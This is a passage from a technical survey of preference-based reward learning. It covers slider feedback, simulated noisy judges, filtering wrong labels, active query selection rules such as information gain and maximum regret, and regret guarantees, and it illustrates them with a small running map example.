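A slider lets the judge show both the direction and strength of her preference. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people place a slider between −1 (a strong preference for one path) and 1 (a strong preference for the other). Their model calculates the slider position by dividing the difference in reward by the largest difference between any two available paths. On the map, the largest difference is 4, between the road route and the mud route. The road beats the cut corner by 3, which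 puts the slider at 0.75, and the cut corner beats the mud by 1, which puts it at 0.25. Sliders can saturate too, because some judges may push them to the end before the difference reaches its maximum, so the agent also estimates where that happens.

The model then adds a normally distributed error to the judge's intended rating. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, a judge who intends a rating of 0.25 gives one on the wrong side of the midpoint less than 1% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.3, this happens about 20% of the time.

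Wilde and colleagues compared sliders with a three-way choice (the first path, the second, or about equal) in a driving simulation with ten reward features. They scored how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. At noise 0.1, after 20 randomly chosen questions, the score was about 0.64 with the three-way choice and 0.76 with the slider. With questions chosen to be informative, the scores were about 0.8 and 0.9. At noise 0.3 every method did worse. The slider still learned more accurate weights and produced behaviour with higher reward, but it was barely better at predicting further answers, partly because high noise makes almost any answer plausible.

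The simulation produced the three-way choices by rounding a noisy slider position, so both kinds of answer had the same underlying error. Real people may find sliders harder to use accurately. In two studies, 18 and 14 people taught a robot how to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted further answers significantly better than ten choices did, but people did not rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher with sliders, and they found choices easier. A noise level of 0.35 best fitted three pilot participants. Wilde and colleagues suspect that their model of the error is inaccurate.

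### Simulated judges and their mistakes

The Bradley–Terry rule describes a judge who mostly errs on close calls. People may also press the wrong button, call a tie or forget the start of a clip. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of simulated judges with such faults, so that researchers could test a learning method against each fault separately. The core of their model is

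$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_A - G_B)}}, \qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \gamma^{L-t} r_t,$$

where $L$ is the length of the clip. The constant $\beta$ plays the role of the temperature, and a higher value means fewer mistakes. If $\gamma = 1$, $G$ is the ordinary summed reward. If $\gamma$ is below 1, earlier steps count for less.

| Simulated judge | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | always picks the higher total | $\beta \to \infty$ |
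| Stochastic | errs mostly on close calls | $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer at a constant rate | 10% |
| Skip | declines if neither total reaches a threshold | threshold above 0 |
| Equal | calls a tie if the totals are close | threshold above 0 |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |

For clips A and B, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the judge's chance of picking A from 95% to 82%. An agent that assumes $\beta = 1$ then infers a reward gap of 1.5 instead of 3. This error does no harm if all the fitted rewards shrink by the same factor, because the ranking of policies stays the same, but it can do harm if the agent has fixed some rewards in advance. For example, if the road reward is fixed at −1 and the judge's $\beta$ is 0.3, the agent estimates the mud reward at −1.9 and goes straight through the mud.

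A constant error rate causes a different problem, because the judge also gets obvious cases wrong. If the estimated totals of two clips differ by 10, a correct answer barely changes the estimate, while a wrong answer changes it about 22,000 times as much. Fitting therefore shrinks the gap until the model predicts mistakes about as often as they occur. Christiano and colleagues assumed a fixed chance that the judge answers at random, which limits this effect.

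Short-sightedness matters more in longer clips. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has a weight of 0.81 in a three-step clip but only 0.006 in a 50-step clip. Even in short clips, short-sightedness can create a preference between clips with equal totals. A clip that crosses mud first and then takes two road steps has the same total, −6, as one that ends in the mud, but a short-sighted judge who makes no other errors always prefers the clip with the mud at the start.

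Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. PEBBLE first explores without reward, and rescores all its stored experience whenever the estimated reward changes. PrefPPO is an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method. Both learned fairly well from judges who gave no wrong answers, but often did poorly with the Mistake and Stochastic judges. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, judges who declared ties or skipped questions led to better results than the Oracle did. This makes sense for ties, because a forced choice doesn't record that two clips are nearly equal.

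### Filtering out wrong answers

One way to handle wrong answers is to find and discard them. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors in the data, so *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) treats an answer as suspect if the current reward estimate makes it very unlikely. The method keeps answers whose loss is below a threshold, which becomes stricter during training. It reverses any answer that the estimate gives less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, and ignores the rest until the next check.

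A bad early reward estimate could cause correct answers to be discarded, which would reinforce its errors. To reduce this risk, Cheng and colleagues first train the reward network to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so it does not start from random values.

They compared the method with modified versions of PEBBLE on simulated robots, using a judge who gave the wrong answer 30% of the time. One version uses label smoothing, which replaces the recorded 1 and 0 of each answer with 0.95 and 0.05. Another drops the answers with the highest loss, up to 30% of the total.

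| Method | Two-legged walker (return) | Four-legged walker (return) | Button press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping high-loss answers | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Both filtering methods helped on every task. Label smoothing had almost no effect, as Lee and colleagues had also found. The results varied widely between runs. RIME's success rate on the hammer task had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so its lead over the simpler filter on that task is uncertain.

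Errors reduce performance even with filtering. With 500 answers, RIME's return on the two-legged walker was 909 at an error rate of 10%, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the number of answers at 30% raised the return to 741, still well below the returns from 500 answers at the lower error rates.

In a navigation test, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also found that its method lost its advantage over an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit as errors increased. The researchers measured the distance between the learned and true distributions of safety costs. Without errors, the distance was 16.8 for their method and 42.7 for the Bradley–Terry fit. At an error rate of 10% the distances were 36.8 and 60.1, but at 30% they were 82.8 and 79.6. In a driving task, the two methods had similar distances throughout, which rose only from about 6 to about 10.

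Researchers still simulate mistakes of this kind. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) follows B-Pref's scheme and alters 16% or 28% of the answers in its tests. Others also use answers from people. *PrefMoE* (2026) includes crowdsourced comparisons in its experiments, and one of its baselines is a version of RIME for fixed datasets.

Cheng and colleagues also tried RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students compared clips of a one-legged robot that was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 answers and clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

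Disagreement with a written reward is not always a mistake, however. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, human answers contradicted the written reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets from a task with a simulated hand and a pen. The paper treats this as noise, and in its tests with artificial errors, learning got worse as the error rate approached 50%. But random mistakes cannot push the rate of disagreement above 50%. These people were probably judging by something other than the summed reward, such as the quality of the decisions, and a filter designed for random errors cannot correct that.

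## Which comparisons should the agent ask for?

Choosing pairs of clips at random wastes many of the judge's answers. On the running map, both clips in a pair may consist of three road steps, so the judge picks each one half the time, whatever the penalty for mud. In another pair, one clip may enter the goal while the other enters mud, and the agent can already predict which she will pick. The agent can avoid such pairs through active querying, which means scoring many possible queries and asking the highest-scoring one.

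A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) point out that a comparison gives at most one bit. At best, therefore, twenty answers can single out one reward function from about a million. Real answers give much less. If the agent can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, it gains at most 0.29 bits on average, and the judge's random errors lower this further.

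### The value of one answer

Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is. If the judge picks one clip with probability $p$, the entropy of her answer is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ and 0 when the answer is certain. Information gain is the amount by which the agent expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward function $r$:

$$\text{gain} = h\big(\mathbb{E}_r[P(A \succ B \mid r)]\big) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[h(P(A \succ B \mid r))\big].$$

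Both averages are over the reward functions the agent still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. The formula takes the agent's total uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that the judge's random errors would leave even if the agent knew the reward.

Suppose the agent considers mud rewards of −1.5, −2.5 and −4 equally likely. It can ask for a comparison of clips A and B, or of two complete routes from the start to the goal. The agent idles for two steps at a reward of 0 after the mud route, so both routes last five steps.

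| Mud reward | Best route | Chance of picking clip A over clip B | Chance of picking the road route over the mud route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | mud | 62% | 27% |
| −2.5 | road | 82% | 73% |
| −4 | road | 95% | 98% |
| Average | | 80% | 66% |

For clips A and B, the average prediction of 80% has an entropy of 0.73 bits. The judge's own randomness accounts for 0.64 bits of that, which leaves a gain of 0.09 bits. For the two routes, the gain is 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32 bits, nearly four times as much, because the three candidates disagree about which route the judge will prefer, while all of them predict that she will prefer clip A.

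A query would yield close to one bit of information if half the candidate reward functions predicted one answer with near certainty and the other half predicted the opposite. The agent could not guess the answer, but the judge would find it easy to give. Information gain avoids pairs whose answer is uncertain only because the judge can hardly tell the clips apart, which Bıyık and colleagues give as a reason to use it with people.

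### Four ways to score a query

An agent with an ensemble of reward networks can choose the pair on which their predictions differ most. Its score is the variance across the networks, numbered $m$:

$$\text{disagreement} = \operatorname{Var}_m\big[\hat P_m(A \succ B)\big].$$

Scoring pairs by how much the networks disagree takes little compute, and a pair scores 0 if every network gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. But this method misses mistakes that all the networks share. Christiano and colleagues used it with their three networks, with mixed results.

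Expected belief change measures how far an answer would move the agent's probabilities:

$$\text{change} = \sum_{q} P(q \mid D) \int \big|\,p(r \mid D, q) - p(r \mid D)\,\big|\, dr.$$

Here $D$ is the set of answers so far and $q$ is the judge's possible answer to the new query. The agent works out what its beliefs would be after each possible answer, measures how much they differ from its current beliefs, and weights each difference by the probability of that answer. This takes much more computation than measuring ensemble disagreement.

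Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced volume removal in 2017 for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If a judge never erred, each answer would rule out some of the possible weights $w$, and the agent would look for a query that rules out as many as possible whichever answer she gives. For judges who err, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, state the score as

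$$\min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \succ B \mid w)],\ \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \succ A \mid w)]\big\}.$$

A serious flaw in this score is that two identical clips get the highest possible value. The judge picks either clip with probability ½, so her answer halves the weight of every candidate, which the agent counts as removing half the volume. But once the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, they are the same as before, so it has learned nothing and the query's information gain is 0. Bıyık and colleagues note that methods based on volume removal rely on the search stopping at a local optimum, and can end up asking about two copies of the same trajectory.

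All four scores can also be high for a comparison that wouldn't help the agent choose a route. Add a dead-end cell of sand above the top left corner of the map, and suppose the agent thinks entering it earns −1 or −5 with equal probability. It can ask the judge to compare a step into sand with a step onto road. She picks the road half the time if sand earns −1 and 98% of the time if it earns −5, so the information gain is 0.26 bits, even though no good route enters the sand in either case.

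The table gives the scores for four queries. The candidate rewards stand in for the ensemble, and the disagreement is a standard deviation. The last column shows how many bits of information the answer gives about which route is best.

| Query | Disagreement | Belief change | Volume removal | Information gain | Bits about the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A or clip B | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
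| Road route or mud route | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Clip A or an identical clip | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Sand step or road step | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |

Under every rule, the agent picks a question about sand over one about clips A and B, although only the answer about A and B could help it choose a route.

Information gain can still save many queries when the aim is to learn the whole reward. In three simulated tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that it led to much faster learning than random choice. The size of the measured advantage depends on the test set. Random actions mostly produce dull trajectories, such as a robot that never hits the object it is supposed to throw. If the test questions also consist mostly of these, random querying can appear to match or beat active querying, so the researchers chose a more varied test set.

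### Short runs from a shared start

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* reports an early test of active querying on clips. Wilson and colleagues' agent shows an expert two short runs from the same state. It estimates the expert's policy directly, without a reward function, and assumes that she prefers the run closer to what her own policy would have done. The distance between two runs is the sum of their differences in state and in action over all steps.

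The researchers tested two ways to choose queries:

- **Query by disagreement.** The agent draws a start state at random and two policies from its posterior. It runs both from that state and asks about the result if the runs differ enough. The threshold is a distance at which the expert would answer correctly 95% of the time. If no state passes after a set number of tries, the agent uses the pair that differed most.
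- **Expected belief change.** The agent generates a set of such pairs and applies the formula above, with policies in place of reward functions.

They compared both methods with random choice on four standard control problems, using a simulated expert who followed a policy written by hand.

| Problem | Task | Benefit of active querying |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | rock an underpowered car out of a valley | large |
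| Cart Pole | balance a pole on a moving cart | large |
| Acrobot | swing a two-link robot up into a handstand | slight |
| Bicycle | keep a bicycle upright | slight |

In Mountain Car, the agent needed more than 500 random queries to perform as well as it did after 50 queries chosen by expected belief change. Many policies behave almost identically there, so random pairs were hard to tell apart and later queries resembled earlier ones. In Acrobot, 25 random queries were enough to learn the expert's policy, so choosing queries by expected belief change could help little. In Bicycle, the researchers started every clip near balance, where bad policies are easy to spot and better ones are common, so random queries also worked well.

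Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every problem except Bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute. The simulated expert answered according to the same model that the agent used to interpret the answers, so these tests don't show how much the methods would help with people.

### Asking only what could change the decision

The sand example suggests scoring a query by what it could do for the policy. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, did this with questions about single rewards instead of clips. Their agent keeps a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that fit what it knows, and finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

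$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'} J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi)\Big],$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the reward is $r$. It then asks about the rewards that could lower this worst case.

Suppose the agent knows only that mud earns between −5 and −1. The road route could earn up to 2 less than the best route if mud earns −1, and the mud route could earn up to 6 less if mud earns −5. The agent can settle the choice with one question, whether mud earns at least −2. If it does, the agent takes the mud route, and otherwise it takes the road. It doesn't need to know the exact reward for mud. This assumes the answer is correct, whereas an agent that learns from noisy comparisons has to work with probabilities.

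Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, applied a similar idea to comparisons of paths. They argue against scoring a learner by the angle between its estimated feature weights and the true ones, as earlier work often did, because inaccurate weights can still lead to the best path and nearly accurate ones can miss it. In a driving simulation with 3,000 random sets of weights, the errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the losses clustered around a few values because many sets of weights produced nearly the same driving.

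Their agent samples possible weights and finds the best path for each. It then looks for two sets of weights, $w$ and $w'$, that are both plausible and would each make the other's best path a costly mistake. With $\xi_w$ for the best path under $w$, and losses written as differences in reward, the score is

$$p(w \mid D)\,p(w' \mid D)\,\Big[R_w(\xi_w) - R_w(\xi_{w'}) + R_{w'}(\xi_{w'}) - R_{w'}(\xi_w)\Big].$$

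Wilde and colleagues mostly use ratios of costs. The agent shows the judge the two paths from the highest-scoring pair of weights. For mud rewards of −1.5 and −4, choosing the wrong route would reduce the reward by 1 in the first case and by 4 in the second, so the bracket equals 5. It equals 2 for −1.5 and −2.5, and 0 for −2.5 and −4, because the road is best under both. The agent therefore compares the road route with the mud route and never asks about sand.

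The researchers used simulated users to compare maximum regret with information gain over ten questions. In a driving task with four features, the two rules performed about equally well overall. With more features, information gain improved little after the sixth question, while maximum regret had brought the typical loss close to zero by the eighth. Maximum regret also performed clearly better in a navigation task.

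Maximum regret also produced easier questions, although its score does not include difficulty. In the simple driving task, the simulated user had a 94% chance of picking the better path with maximum regret and 84% with information gain. In the harder driving task, the chances were 96% and 92%. Maximum regret selects paths that differ a lot in reward, and the simulated user made fewer errors when the difference was large. People may find questions hard for other reasons, and Wilde and colleagues left a study with real users to future work.

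They also tested whether an error measured in one traffic situation predicted the loss in five others. The correlation was 0.92 for the loss on the path but only 0.28 for the error in the weights. Neither measure predicted the loss in new situations in the navigation task, where each weight applied to one area of the map and a new journey could pass through different areas.

The main drawback of maximum regret is that it needs a planner that can quickly find the best path for any set of weights. On large tasks, finding each path could require a full run of reinforcement learning. Bıyık and colleagues propose a rule that needs less computation, for an agent that only needs the best trajectory. In every query, the agent shows the trajectory with the highest estimated reward so far and chooses the other clip by information gain. On the map, the average estimate for mud is −2.67, so the agent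 shows the road route and pairs it with the route that would make the comparison most informative. In simulations, this rule came closest to the best trajectory when there were very few answers. Ordinary information gain sometimes did better, but only after many queries, and it took much longer to compute.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates its approach with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot has only four moves, and two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. The robot would have to ask about all four foods to learn all the person's tastes, but it only has to ask about the apple and the corn to choose a route.

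One option would be to choose queries by how much they reveal about which policy is best. Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against this. The agent would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, which is usually impractical. It could also waste queries on deciding between two policies with almost the same return. Their method therefore looks at differences in return:

1. The agent draws several reward functions from its posterior and finds a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
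2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain,

$$\pi_1, \pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\big(\hat G(\pi) - \hat G(\pi') \mid D\big),$$

where $\hat G(\pi)$ is its belief about the return of $\pi$ and $H$ is entropy.

3. It picks the query whose answer $y$ would give the most information about that difference,

$$q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1) - \hat G(\pi_2);\, (q, y) \mid D\big),$$

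where $I$ is information gain.

4. It asks the query, updates its posterior and repeats. After the last query, it trains a policy on its average estimate of the reward.

On the running map, the candidate policies are the road route and the mud route. Their difference in return is four times the road reward minus twice the mud reward. The goal reward cancels, and the sand reward does not appear. If the road reward is known to be −1, the difference is −1, 1 or 4 for the three possible mud rewards. Once none of the sampled rewards makes the mud route best, the road route is the only candidate left, and the agent has no more comparisons to ask for.

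With a Gaussian process as the reward model, the agent can simply pick the two policies whose difference in expected return has the largest variance, then the query that would leave the smallest variance. The variance is $v^\top \Sigma\, v$, where $v$ lists how much more often one policy visits each state than the other, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the rewards. States that both policies visit equally often don't affect it. This exact calculation treats a comparison as a noisy measurement of the difference in reward, which is an approximation because a comparison has two possible answers.

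The researchers tested the exact version on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated single clips with a number. The table shows the policy regret after 20 queries.

| How the agent chose queries | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information Directed Reward Learning | 2.4 | 2.2 |
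| The same, with candidate policies fixed at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random here, because it spread the queries over the whole corridor. Information Directed Reward Learning started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved to clips further away as the policy learned to travel further. This method took about 40 hours to run, while the simpler methods took two or three. Keeping the candidate policies fixed cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the four-legged robot, but increased regret.

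For larger tasks, Lindner and colleagues trained a neural network on comparisons of short clips using the Bradley–Terry rule, and applied Bayesian estimation only to its last layer. The agent kept three candidate policies and updated them regularly instead of finding new ones for every query. With 1,400 simulated answers per task, it learned faster on average across eight simulated control tasks than agents that chose queries at random or by information gain, but the results varied widely between tasks. It did much better on a hopping robot, about the same on a two-legged walker, and worse than random choice on HalfCheetah, a running robot. The method also took about four times as much computing time. The researchers suspect that much of the variation came from the clips available to ask about, and warn that a method built to find a good policy in one environment may not learn a reward that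 works in others.

### Choosing what counts as the same reward

If the reward has to work elsewhere, the agent needs to know more than the best policy for the training environment, but perhaps still not every parameter. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function $f(r, r')$ that is high when two rewards agree in the ways that count. The agent picks the query after which two random draws from its posterior are expected to agree most:

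$$\arg\max_Q \sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\big[P(q \mid Q, r)\,P(q \mid Q, r')\,f(r, r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r''}\big[P(q \mid Q, r'')\big]}.$$

The sum runs over the two possible answers $q$ to the query $Q$. All the averages use the agent's current beliefs, so the agent can score every query with the same set of sampled rewards.

On the map, let $f$ be 1 if two rewards lead to the same best route and 0 if they don't. Two random draws from the three mud rewards lead to the same best route 56% of the time. The agent expects this to rise to 60% after an answer about clips A and B, and to 71% after an answer about the two routes. An answer about sand would leave it at 56%. If a designer planned to use the reward on a map with a path through the sand, they could choose a different $f$ that would give the sand query a higher score. Ordinary information gain is a special case of the formula.

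Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of $f$. The first measured agreement about the judge's answers, and the second measured agreement about how to rank trajectories. The third used a standard distance between reward functions that ignores differences, such as potential shaping, that leave the best policy unchanged. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers evaluated the learned reward on a different arm model. In another, a simulated judge compared forum posts about pets, and they evaluated the learned reward on posts about philosophy. The new rule beat information gain in both tests.

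The version designed for a given $f$ did not always do best on that $f$. In the forum test, the version that aimed for agreement about answers ended up better at ranking than the version designed for ranking. Ellis and colleagues suggest this may be because the method chooses one query at a time without planning ahead. The method also relies on sampling from a posterior, and they leave its extension to large neural networks to future work.

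### Batches and waiting time

People have to wait while the agent chooses its next question. With volume removal, Bıyık and Sadigh measured average waits of 79 to 189 seconds per query across five simulated tasks. They proposed choosing ten queries at once, which reduced the averages to between 4 and 6 seconds per query. Generating a hundred queries for the slowest task, controlling a swimming robot, would take about seven minutes instead of more than five hours.

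The difficulty with batches is repetition, since the ten highest-scoring queries may be almost identical. Bıyık and Sadigh compared four methods that choose ten queries from a large random sample of pairs:

- **Greedy selection** takes the ten queries with the highest scores.
- **Medoid selection** sorts the best 200 into ten groups of similar queries and takes the most central one from each.
- **Boundary medoid selection** does the same, but only with queries at the outer edge of the 200, which differ more from each other.
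- **Successive elimination** finds the two most similar queries among the 200, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until ten remain.

Of the batch methods tried on a simple test problem, greedy selection learned least from a given number of answers and successive elimination learned most. Choosing queries one at a time did better still, because each choice could use all the earlier answers. But it did poorly when the task was to land a spacecraft or toss a ball into a basket. The researchers suspect that its search over continuous movements got stuck on bad queries, a problem the batch methods avoided by picking from a fixed sample. They acknowledge that this difference also makes the comparison of waiting times somewhat unfair.

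For each of two tasks, ten people then answered 150 questions chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough to learn sensible driving, and about 100 to learn how a person wanted a ball thrown. Some people weren't sure how to judge throws that landed between the two baskets, and the agent's estimates of their preferences remained less certain. The study didn't test randomly chosen questions with people, so it doesn't show how much the selection reduced the number of answers needed.

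### Finding clips worth asking about

All these rules choose among clips the agent can already produce. If it has never opened a door, it has no clip of an open door to show. *UBP2* therefore builds the search for information into the agent's planning. The agent learns ensembles of networks that predict the reward, the next state and the long-term value of each action. It imagines many action sequences of $H$ steps and looks for those with the highest

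$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H + \lambda_q \sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\mu^r$ and $\mu^q$ are the average predictions of reward and long-term value. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the next state ($d$) and the long-term value ($q$), and the weights $\lambda$ set how much the agent gives up to explore. The agent takes the first action of the best plan and then plans again.

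To choose queries, the agent cuts ten-step segments from its stored trajectories and uses each reward network to compute the chance that the first segment in a pair will win. The pair's score is the average of these chances plus their standard deviation. For example, the road route against the mud route would score 0.66 + 0.30 = 0.96. The score favours promising behaviour as well as disagreement between the networks, so a pair in which every network is certain that the first segment will win scores even higher, at 1, although the agent would learn almost nothing from the answer.

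The researchers tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, using 500 to 10,000 answers per task from a simulated judge. They averaged the success rate over all of training, so a method that learned earlier scored higher.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| No scoring of pairs | 69.3% |
| No uncertainty in planning and no scoring of pairs | 62.6% |

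Scoring the pairs made a clear difference, but including reward uncertainty in the planning barely changed the average. On the door-opening task, leaving out that uncertainty raised success from 70.7% to 84.5%, although the ablations used only five runs per task. The scoring rule mattered far more on that task. When the agent instead asked about the pairs whose answers were hardest to predict, it succeeded only 0.1% of the time, perhaps because the judge answers such pairs at random.

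## What do the theorems guarantee about regret and the number of queries?

A theorem about regret covers every task that meets its assumptions, including the hardest one, while each experiment on choosing queries covers a few tasks. Most of these theorems describe how regret grows with the number of rounds $T$. Regret "of order $\sqrt{T}$" is at most some constant times $\sqrt{T}$, leaving out logarithms. The constant can depend on the size of the task and can be very large.

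### Which losses count?

An agent that learns from comparisons runs two policies in every round, so a definition of cumulative regret has to specify how to count their losses. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, average them:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi'_t)\big]}{2}.$$

*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* adds the two losses instead of averaging them, so its regret figures are twice as large as they would be with an average. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, count only one of the two losses. Their motivating example is a chatbot that offers two replies, and they assume that the user keeps the better one.

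The choice matters because their algorithm picks the other reply at random in every round. Suppose an agent on the running map has found the road route and keeps comparing it with a route picked at random from the three. The regret is zero if only the road run counts, but averaging the two losses gives about 1.2 per round, however long the agent continues.

Pacchiano and colleagues also consider measuring regret by lost comparisons instead of lost reward. The best policy would beat the mud route 98% of the time, so the mud route's regret would be 48 percentage points, the excess over an even chance. A route that lost 400 points of reward would have only slightly more regret, at 50 percentage points. The two measures are equivalent up to a constant only when returns are close together.

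Cumulative regret also differs from the regret of the final policy, which some papers call simple regret. An agent that compares the road with the mud route in each of 100 rounds has a cumulative regret of 200, but it can still choose the road as its final policy. Low cumulative regret guarantees that the agent's policies are good on average over the rounds, but not that the last one is good.

Query complexity is the number of rounds in which the agent asks the judge for an answer. It can be much smaller than $T$, because the agent can run two policies without asking about them.

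### What the theorems assume

The theorems about comparisons usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the agent knows the link function, which converts a difference in total reward into a preference probability (usually the Bradley–Terry rule). They also usually assume that the judge compares whole trajectories, produced by the two policies whose regret the theorem bounds.

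On the map, the features could be the three kinds of terrain, so $d = 3$. If the agent has to learn a separate reward for each of the four moves in each of the eight cells, $d = 32$.

Short clips break the third assumption. The proofs relate the regret of each round to the information in its answer. Two policies with very different returns produce trajectories with very different features, so a high-regret round is also informative. With clips, a high-regret round may be uninformative. If the agent runs the road route and the mud route but shows only the last step of each, both clips show it entering the goal, and it has lost 4 units of reward without learning anything about mud.

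The second assumption is also less plausible for clips, because people judging clips that stop midway seem to respond more to a segment's regret than to its summed reward.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) allows long trajectories to be cut where discounting has made the rest negligible, but the shortened trajectories are still long. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the agent has to keep about 460 steps so that the rest adds at most 1 to a total of up to 100.

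### Dueling Posterior Sampling

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Novoseller, Wei and colleagues proved what they believe was the first regret guarantee in the field. Their agent keeps one posterior over the transition probabilities and another over the rewards. Each round has five steps.

1. The agent draws a complete model of the task from its posteriors, with one set of transition probabilities and one reward for every action in every state.
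2. It computes the best policy for that model, as if the model were correct.
3. It draws a second model independently and computes the best policy for that one.
4. It runs each policy for one episode and asks the judge which run was better.
5. It updates both posteriors.

The agent updates its transition model by counting where each action led. It fits the rewards with the same penalised least squares as for sum feedback, but replaces the single segment's visit counts with the second run's counts minus the first run's. It also replaces the reported total with ½ if the judge preferred the second run and −½ if she preferred the first.

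The agent draws its next reward functions from a normal distribution around this estimate. The distribution is narrow in directions that the comparisons have covered well and wide elsewhere.

Suppose the agent on the map knows every reward except the one for mud, which it believes is about −2.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The mud route looks best when a draw is above −2, which happens 31% of the time. The two policies therefore differ in 43% of rounds, and only those rounds provide information about mud. Once the belief moves to −4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, only about 3 draws in 100,000 favour the mud route. The agent explores less as it becomes more certain, without the designer setting a schedule.

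Novoseller and colleagues prove that the expected regret, adding both losses, grows at a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A},$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions, where $T$ counts single steps instead of rounds. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

The proof compares the squared regret in each round with the information gained from the answer about which policy is best. This ratio eventually stays below $SA/2$. The agent's initial uncertainty about the best policy is finite, which limits the total information it can gain, so its regret cannot stay large indefinitely.

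The result covers only episodes of fixed length with finitely many states and actions. It is Bayesian, so it averages over tasks drawn from the agent's prior and does not bound the regret on the worst task. It also assumes a linear link function, in which the chance of preferring a run rises in proportion to the gap in total reward. With a slope of 0.1, the judge would prefer the road route to the mud route 90% of the time, compared with 98% under the Bradley–Terry rule.

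The rate is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee after any particular number of rounds. This is because the proof relies on the estimated transitions having converged. Even if the rate held from the start, the regret bound for a task with eight states, four actions and five-step episodes would take about 7,100 rounds to fall below the most that any agent could lose. The algorithm did well in three simulated tasks, including tests where the answers followed a logistic model, which the theorem does not cover.

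### Bounds for a finite number of rounds

Pacchiano and colleagues proved bounds that hold after any number of rounds. Their agent keeps every policy that could still be the best one, given its uncertainty about the reward. From these candidates it runs the pair with the largest

$$\big\|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\big\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{\big(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\big)^\top V^{-1} \big(\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi')\big)}.$$

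Here $\phi(\pi)$ lists the features that policy $\pi$ is expected to collect, and $V$ sums the squared feature differences from earlier rounds. The score is high if the two policies differ in ways that earlier comparisons did not test. Both policies could still be optimal, so neither should lose much reward, and the losses shrink as the agent eliminates candidates.

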